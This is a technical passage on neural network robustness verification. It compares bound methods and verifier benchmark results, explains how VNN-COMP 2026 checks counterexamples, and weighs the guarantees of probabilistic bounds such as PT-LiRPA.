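The proof takes a few lines, but a verifier that treats neurons separately can fail to find it. In an example with a single pair and one input, x − x0 lies in [−1, 1], w = 1 and γ = 0.1. Both z1 and z2 range over [−0.9, 1.1], so both neurons are unstable. IBP treats zero as a possible output for both, so its lower bound is 0, which proves nothing. CROWN with its default slopes gives −0.9. α-CROWN can still recover the exact value, 0.1, by using a slope of 1/2 for the ReLU inside the maximum and 1 for the other two, which averages z1 and z2. Taking the minimum over several pairs adds unstable neurons that need upper lines, and those lines stay loose even when the lower slopes are tuned. Adding pairs or shrinking γ makes the instance harder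 without changing the answer.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances, with a limit of 600 seconds each. Every instance carries the label "robust".

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly called non-robust | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
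| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight wrong claims to numerical tolerances. Several came from instances where they used MILP to find the exact distance to the nearest counterexample, then set the perturbation radius to 0.999 times that distance. In the two-neuron network, that radius would be ε = 0.4995, where the true minimum margin is 0.001. A solver that accepts violations of up to 0.001 would treat the worst input as a counterexample.

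These mistakes are the opposite of an invalid lower bound because the verifier's A is too low. It has reported a margin of zero or less at some input, although every input's margin is positive. An invalid A can also make a sound L fail the check against the attack, so the counterexample needs checking too.

These 225 instances are all labeled "robust", so they can't reveal a false proof. A program that always answered "robust" would get a perfect score. Troxell and colleagues found the MILP bug in a separate test, where they set the radius slightly above the exact distance so that a counterexample had to exist. A test suite needs both robust and non-robust instances.

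Some of the labels are also less certain than others. Algebra guarantees the labels for the paired neurons, but those for the exact-distance instances depend on a MILP solver with its own tolerances. The labels for 22 polynomial networks come from a numerical search for the decision boundary from 50 random starting points. This search is in effect another attack, so it could have missed a crossing.

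The kind of instance matters as much as the total number proved. PyRAT proved all 14 paired-neuron instances and NeuralSAT proved 6, but on the 31 exact-distance instances NeuralSAT proved 27 and PyRAT proved 19. To help explain such differences, Troxell and colleagues describe each instance with five numbers. The last column gives their values for the two-neuron network at ε = 0.3, assuming many samples spread evenly over the box.

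| Difficulty measure | What it estimates | Two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sampled margin | How close the instance is to a counterexample | about 0.4 |
| Relative IBP gap | How loose IBP is, compared with that margin | (0.4 + 0.2)/0.4 = 1.5 |
| Unstable fraction | The share of neurons that need a relaxation | 1 |
| Local-region complexity | The logarithm of the number of different slopes found | log 4 ≈ 1.4 |
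| Effective gradient dimension | How many inputs the margin is sensitive to at once | 1.25 |

The fifth measure adds the absolute values of the slope's entries, squares the total, divides it by the sum of the squared entries, and averages the result over the samples. It is 1 where the margin depends on one input and 2 where it depends equally on two. In the two-neuron network, it is 0 in the flat wedge, 1 where both neurons are on, and 2 in the other two regions, each of which fills a quarter of the box.

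The measures can offer clues about why a verifier fails. In an older set of image classifiers, seven instances were each proved by at most two of the five verifiers, and all seven have an effective dimension above 1,000. Like other relative gaps, the relative IBP gap is unreliable when the margin is close to zero.

### Hidden counterexamples

Most competition benchmarks have no known answers. If no tool produces a valid counterexample, the organisers accept every claimed proof, so a tool loses 150 points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. False proofs are therefore most likely to go unnoticed on the instances where attacks fail.

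SoundnessBench targets this weakness. The α,β-CROWN team designed some of its instances to contain counterexamples that PGD and similar attacks have difficulty finding. These instances are known not to be robust, so any proof that one is robust can be identified as false even if every attack fails. The 2026 competition used 60 SoundnessBench instances on two networks, one of them a residual network. Both use only common layers, so most tools should be able to load them.

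The competition also includes SAT ReLU, a set of 100 networks that encode logical formulas with known answers. Half of the formulas have a solution, which corresponds to a counterexample, so a verifier that always claimed a proof would be wrong on 50 networks. But both sets are artificial, and a verifier that passes them may still have errors in code that these simple networks never use.

### Counterexample checking in VNN-COMP 2026

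Earlier editions of the competition allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the specification's constraints by up to a small fixed amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that applying this tolerance to the input region changes the problem. For example, in the two-neuron network at ε = 0.4999, the true minimum margin is 0.0002, so the input is robust. With an input tolerance of 0.001, a tool could submit x1 = 0.5009, where the margin is −0.0018. The organisers would then have had to accept both this counterexample and another tool's correct proof of robustness.

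In 2026 the submitted input had to lie inside the original region, with no tolerance. The organisers ran the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and ignored any output values the tool had supplied. They then classified the counterexample:

| Submitted input | Output in the reference run | Points for the counterexample | Effect on tools that claimed a proof |
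|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | Violates the property | Full | Penalty |
| Inside the region | Within 0.0001 of a violation | Full | None |
| Outside the region | Not relevant | −150 | None |

The second row covers borderline cases, where a tool may find a violation that the reference run doesn't because of the tool's arithmetic. Two contradictory answers can both earn full points. At ε = 0.49998, for example, the minimum margin is 0.00004, so a proof is correct, but a tool that submits the worst input as a counterexample also receives 10 points. The effect of the tolerance also depends on the scale of the outputs. If someone divided the last layer's weights and constants by 10,000, even a margin of 0.4 would shrink to 0.00004 and fall within the tolerance.

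Fixing the software version makes the verdicts reproducible, but the reference run also uses finite-precision arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that extremely close cases may still change class depending on how the calculation is done.

### Bounds that hold only with some probability

Some methods deliberately give up certainty to get tighter bounds. SobolBox, another 2026 competition tool, searches for the highest and lowest outputs it can reach and reports a proof if that range contains no violation. It uses attack bounds as if they were sound, and its developer describes these answers as unsound but high-confidence.

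*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents PT-LiRPA, which runs the network on many random inputs from the region and records the lowest and highest value entering each hidden neuron. It uses these as intermediate bounds for CROWN or α-CROWN. The intervals are usually too narrow, so the relaxation built on them may exclude values that the neuron can take.

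The weaker of their two guarantees covers only part of the region. For one side of one neuron's interval, n samples give a bound that holds on at least a fraction R of the region with probability 1 − Rⁿ. With 4,603 samples, the bound holds on at least 99.9% of the region with 99% probability. This does not prove robustness, because counterexamples can occupy a very small share of the region. In the two-neuron network, the input is not robust at ε = 0.51, but counterexamples fill only about 1% of the box.

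The stronger guarantee is meant to cover the whole region. The method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, to estimate how far the true limit lies beyond the most extreme samples, based on their spacing. It widens each interval by this amount. If p is the chance of error on each side of an interval and the network has m neurons, all the intervals hold with probability at least 1 − 2mp. This guarantee depends on the samples following a particular limiting distribution, which the method assumes but does not prove.

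Marzari and colleagues compared the resulting output ranges with α-CROWN's and with the exact ranges from MILP, for one image and one digit classifier. These are the first four of the ten outputs, with the mean width over all ten:

| Method | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP (exact) | [−17.26, −15.49] | [36.94, 39.06] | [−6.64, −4.39] | [3.39, 5.95] | 2.28 |
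| α-CROWN (proved) | [−17.77, −15.20] | [36.38, 39.45] | [−7.17, −3.83] | [3.12, 6.56] | 3.18 |
| α-CROWN with PT-LiRPA (probabilistic) | [−17.44, −15.38] | [36.66, 39.33] | [−6.92, −4.11] | [3.26, 6.10] | 2.66 |

PT-LiRPA removes 58% of α-CROWN's excess width, and each of its ten ranges contains the exact range. But ten outputs for one image can't confirm a 99% guarantee. Marzari and colleagues don't state the value of p they used for these ranges. A related experiment on the same network uses p = 0.01, which is far too large for the formula to guarantee anything about more than 1,000 neurons together.

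Their small worked example shows how such a bound can fail. The exact output range is [−33.0, 18.89]. Applying the sampling method directly to the output, including the extra widening, gives [−34.02, 18.83], whose upper bound is invalid because it is below the true maximum. Using the sampled intervals inside CROWN gives a valid range of [−34.91, 24.3], compared with [−42, 24.3] for ordinary CROWN. The looseness of the relaxation can make up for intervals that are too narrow, but this is not guaranteed.

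The same caution applies to counts of proofs. On 24 instances from a TinyImageNet benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 15 properties and left 6 undecided. With PT-LiRPA, it reported those 6 as robust too, bringing the total to 21. If each of the 21 answers independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 19%. The risk per instance may also exceed 1%, because branch and bound draws new samples for every subproblem, while the formula covers only one round of sampling. A results table should therefore list the 15 proofs and the 21 probabilistic answers in separate columns, and state the probability and its assumptions beside the probabilistic answers.
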